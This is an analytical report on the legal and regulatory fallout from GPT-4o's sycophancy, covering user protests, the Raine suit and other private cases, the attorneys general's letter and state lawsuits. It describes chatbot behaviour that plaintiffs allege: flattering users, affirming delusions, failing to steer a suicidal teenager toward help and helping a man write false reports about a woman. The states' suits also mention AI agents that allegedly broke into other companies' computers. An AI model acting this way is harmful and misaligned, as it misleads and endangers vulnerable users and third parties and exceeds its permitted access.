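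This reading has some merit. GPT-4o was measurably more sycophantic than GPT-5, and someone who mistakes constant agreement for understanding will feel they have lost a friend when the model is taken away. In experiments, people often prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that challenges them. The protesters were also far more persistent than the people who had mocked the April update.

But the April update lasted about five days, while GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it in August. People had built up working habits and long histories with it, and many would have resented losing any model they had used for that long. OpenAI had ended the April complaints by restoring a version people knew, but it caused the August complaints by taking one away.

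People can also become attached to models that aren't known for flattery. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who missed the personality of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. It also describes a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which about 200 people attended five days before the GPT-5 launch. The funeral took place even though Anthropic had given customers two months' notice that it was retiring the models.

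Most users did not leave OpenAI, either. The company kept GPT-5 as the default throughout the protest, and free users could not switch back to GPT-4o, yet ChatGPT's weekly users kept increasing. Altman reported that API traffic roughly doubled in the first 24 hours after the launch, so developers were eager to try the new model while many consumers were demanding the old one. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a widespread rejection of GPT-5, but they don't prove that anyone wanted more candor, since GPT-5 was also more capable.

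OpenAI could test the question directly by giving two similar groups of users different versions of ChatGPT, equally capable and equally warm, one of which corrected their mistakes more often. The trial would need to run for months and let both groups keep their old conversations, and OpenAI has published no such test. The launch of GPT-5 changed all of those things in a single day, and OpenAI reversed part of the change the next day.

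## Did the episode cost OpenAI in the courts and with regulators?

OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over a chatbot that plaintiffs call dangerously agreeable, but the best-documented conversations in them took place with versions of GPT-4o other than the April update. The most prominent case concerns a teenager who died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing that update. The April episode has mattered in court mainly because OpenAI explained it so frankly in its postmortems, which plaintiffs and state officials now quote as admissions about GPT-4o as a whole.

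### From screenshots to questions for enforcers

In July 2025, Georgetown Law published its brief for readers including "enforcers," the officials who bring cases against companies. The four technologists who wrote it had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department. They asked what OpenAI had known about sycophancy before 25 April, and what its internal research and messages would reveal. Lawyers ask for the same material in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

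They were responding to a June New York Times article about people whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally" reinforce harmful behavior. Whether the agreeableness was unintentional soon became the subject of a legal dispute.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, followed in October with a *First Amended Complaint* that accuses both defendants of selling a defective product, failing to warn of its dangers, negligence and wrongful death. The amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the new complaint.

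The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make people psychologically dependent on it through five features: memory, humanlike mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions," a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. But their central accusation is that OpenAI once required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, dropped that requirement in May 2024, and weakened its protections again in February 2025. A jury could find OpenAI liable for those changes without deciding anything about sycophancy.

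The family's lawyers also cite the April episode to support their claim that GPT-4o flattered users even in a crisis. They quote the first postmortem as an admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous," but don't mention there that OpenAI was describing an update it released after Adam's death. The quotation therefore can't show how ChatGPT treated him or what OpenAI knew at the time. A Lawdragon (2026) profile that the family's law firm posted on its website similarly mentions the rollback alongside the death, noting that they were less than three weeks apart.

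Other evidence is more relevant to what OpenAI knew before 11 April. The company admitted that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the puzzling emails in March had alerted the company to the problem. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Kwon's account could help the defense, because he described the problem as behavior "we hadn't seen before."

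The rollback restored the March version, which had been ChatGPT's default when Adam died. Plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI recognized sycophancy as a safety problem and then put a sycophantic model back into use. OpenAI could reply that it chose the less sycophantic of the two versions.

OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance, so the Raines overstate their case when they allege that the company didn't acknowledge the safety problems until they sued.

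On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said in a post that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. According to Fortune (2025), the company also said that GPT-5 showed significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance. OpenAI later introduced parental controls. The Raines call the explanation about long exchanges a distraction, saying ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

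The family also cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. By the family's account, GPT-4o scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations. OpenAI had adopted the second test because it was more realistic, and the family argues that the lower score shows the earlier testing was inadequate.

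OpenAI's conduct in the case has also brought bad publicity. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that the company expressed its "deepest sympathies" to the family but also asked for a list of everyone who had attended Adam's memorial. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment." The request can lower people's opinion of OpenAI even if they never noticed ChatGPT's flattery.

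### Dozens more private suits

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one court manage the evidence and legal questions the cases share. The order from the Superior Court of California (2026) covers suits from at least four counties. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that in July plaintiffs' lawyers expected the total to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. Four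 more people or families sued in San Francisco on 14 October.

Some plaintiffs make agreeableness more central to their case than the Raines do. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o confirmed Lines's belief that he was Jesus Christ and promised to stay with him "forever and always," and that OpenAI deliberately designed the model to foster emotional dependence. The plea for help described in the complaint dates from 28 March 2025, four weeks before the April update and probably within days of the March version's release.

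In other cases, the alleged victim was someone other than the ChatGPT user, so she could not have protected herself by recognizing the flattery. One woman says GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical reports, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). In April 2026 a judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended. The same month, a federal judge refused to halt a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, 2026). A separate state case concerns his mother's death.

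A court might still find that the April update contributed to a person's decline, since heavy users would have talked to it during a much longer history with GPT-4o. But the update's five days were just over 1 percent of GPT-4o's time as ChatGPT's default, and neither the Raines nor Florida, in its later suit, connects a particular injury to those days.

### The attorneys general borrow OpenAI's words

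The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* notes. On 9 December, a large group of state and territorial attorneys general (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs."

The letter is the clearest example of public officials using the April episode. They defined sycophancy partly in words from OpenAI's second postmortem, as validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. They cited the same document to explain how training on thumbs-up ratings can cause such behavior. They also treated OpenAI's account of one faulty update as evidence about the whole industry, writing that "developers" admit sycophancy can raise safety concerns but citing only OpenAI.

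The attorneys general warned that the companies might be breaking laws against defective products and deceptive practices. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 changes, several of which address failures in the April launch. The companies were to test for sycophancy before a release, keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, and have a procedure for recalling a dangerous model. They were also to notify users who had received harmful answers, a step Georgetown Law had asked about in July.

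Another demand was for a permanent on-screen warning about harmful outputs. Such a warning might help a company defend itself against a failure-to-warn claim, but the banner experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggests it would do little for users.

### Florida's suit

At least five of the officials who signed the letter had sued OpenAI by the following October. Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

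Florida describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025 to draw users into longer conversations, collect more training data and sell more expensive subscriptions. It cites Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. Florida says that Brooks bought a subscription as soon as ChatGPT told him he needed one to continue his work. If so, Brooks became a paying customer because he mistook flattery for honest judgment, and OpenAI's legal problem came later.

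The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no." That is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is often the right answer.

Like the Raines, Florida quotes the first postmortem and applies it to GPT-4o in general. It names five people who used the model "to devastating effect" and then cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o was overly supportive. One of the five, Adam Raine, could not have used the version OpenAI was describing. Florida prosecutors are also criminally investigating ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the 17 April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General. The shooting took place a week before the update.

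The December letter, which Florida's attorney general signed, said that training can cause sycophancy the developer didn't intend. The following June, the state called ChatGPT's manipulation of users "purposeful." The postmortems support the December description better, because they are evidence of carelessness rather than intent.

### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't.

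The states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix say the allegation covers the sycophancy of "some of OpenAI's models," so it doesn't depend on the April update.

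Much of the states' case concerns issues other than flattery, including poor tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. OpenAI would have faced some of these claims even if ChatGPT had been perfectly candid.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) pointed out that all of the states' allegations may concern events before then. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

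The company also told Levy (2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*) that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or other productive purposes, and that they average less than 15 minutes a day. Those figures are fair evidence that typical teenagers don't depend on the chatbot, but they reveal little about the heaviest users. The Raines allege that Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and a few users like him would barely change the average.

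Judges in nine states are due to consider similar claims, and British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The cost could be large. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, which resolved claims by nearly every state. That is almost as much as OpenAI's annualized revenue for 2025, by Sacra's estimate, and many times what OpenAI would have lost if five million subscribers had canceled over the April update. Meta's settlement doesn't predict what OpenAI will pay, because far fewer states have sued OpenAI and the courts have yet to decide whether their allegations are true.

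### How many users were in distress?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentages of users who showed signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT in a given week. Platformer converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
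| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures measure how many users seemed to be in distress, not how many ChatGPT had harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many with a mental illness, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. If 0.07 percent of people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week without ChatGPT, OpenAI would find 560,000 such users even if ChatGPT had made nobody worse. Platformer noted that nearly a quarter of Americans experience some mental illness each year, though a yearly rate for all conditions can't be compared directly with a weekly rate for two.

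The figures are also a poor guide to the April update because OpenAI took its sample after it released GPT-5, which was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that earlier in 2025 the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It may therefore have no comparable figure for the five days of the update or the weeks before it.

The estimates could also miss people harmed by sycophancy. Someone who left a good job because ChatGPT praised a hopeless business plan would show no sign of psychosis. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range describes how many people might be vulnerable, so it doesn't measure harm either. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare similar users of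 more and less sycophantic versions and see whose condition got worse.

### A cost of visible flattery?

Most of OpenAI's legal trouble over sycophancy comes from harm that people didn't recognize as it was happening. The states' theory depends on this, because they say ChatGPT's agreeableness misled people into trusting it, and someone who posted its praise as a joke wasn't misled. The users in the most serious cases seem to have mistaken the chatbot's support for understanding or honest judgment.

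The lawsuits would also be much the same if OpenAI had never released the April update. Before the update, Adam Raine had died, Lines had asked for help, and the shooting in Florida had taken place. GPT-4o would have remained the default until August, and the plaintiffs would still have had their chat logs and OpenAI's changes to its rules.

However, they would have had less to quote without the episode, which gave them a public admission that GPT-4o could be sycophantic, an explanation of how training had caused it, and a definition that attorneys general adopted. The episode may also have made officials less willing to accept OpenAI's assurances about safety, which would be a loss of legal goodwill and so damage to its brand. But the attorneys general sent the same warning to 12 other companies, so the letter is poor evidence that they had lost patience with OpenAI in particular.

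The distinction between visible and hidden sycophancy isn't always clear in these cases. Brooks suspected that ChatGPT was flattering him and repeatedly asked whether his discovery was real, but he still believed its assurances.
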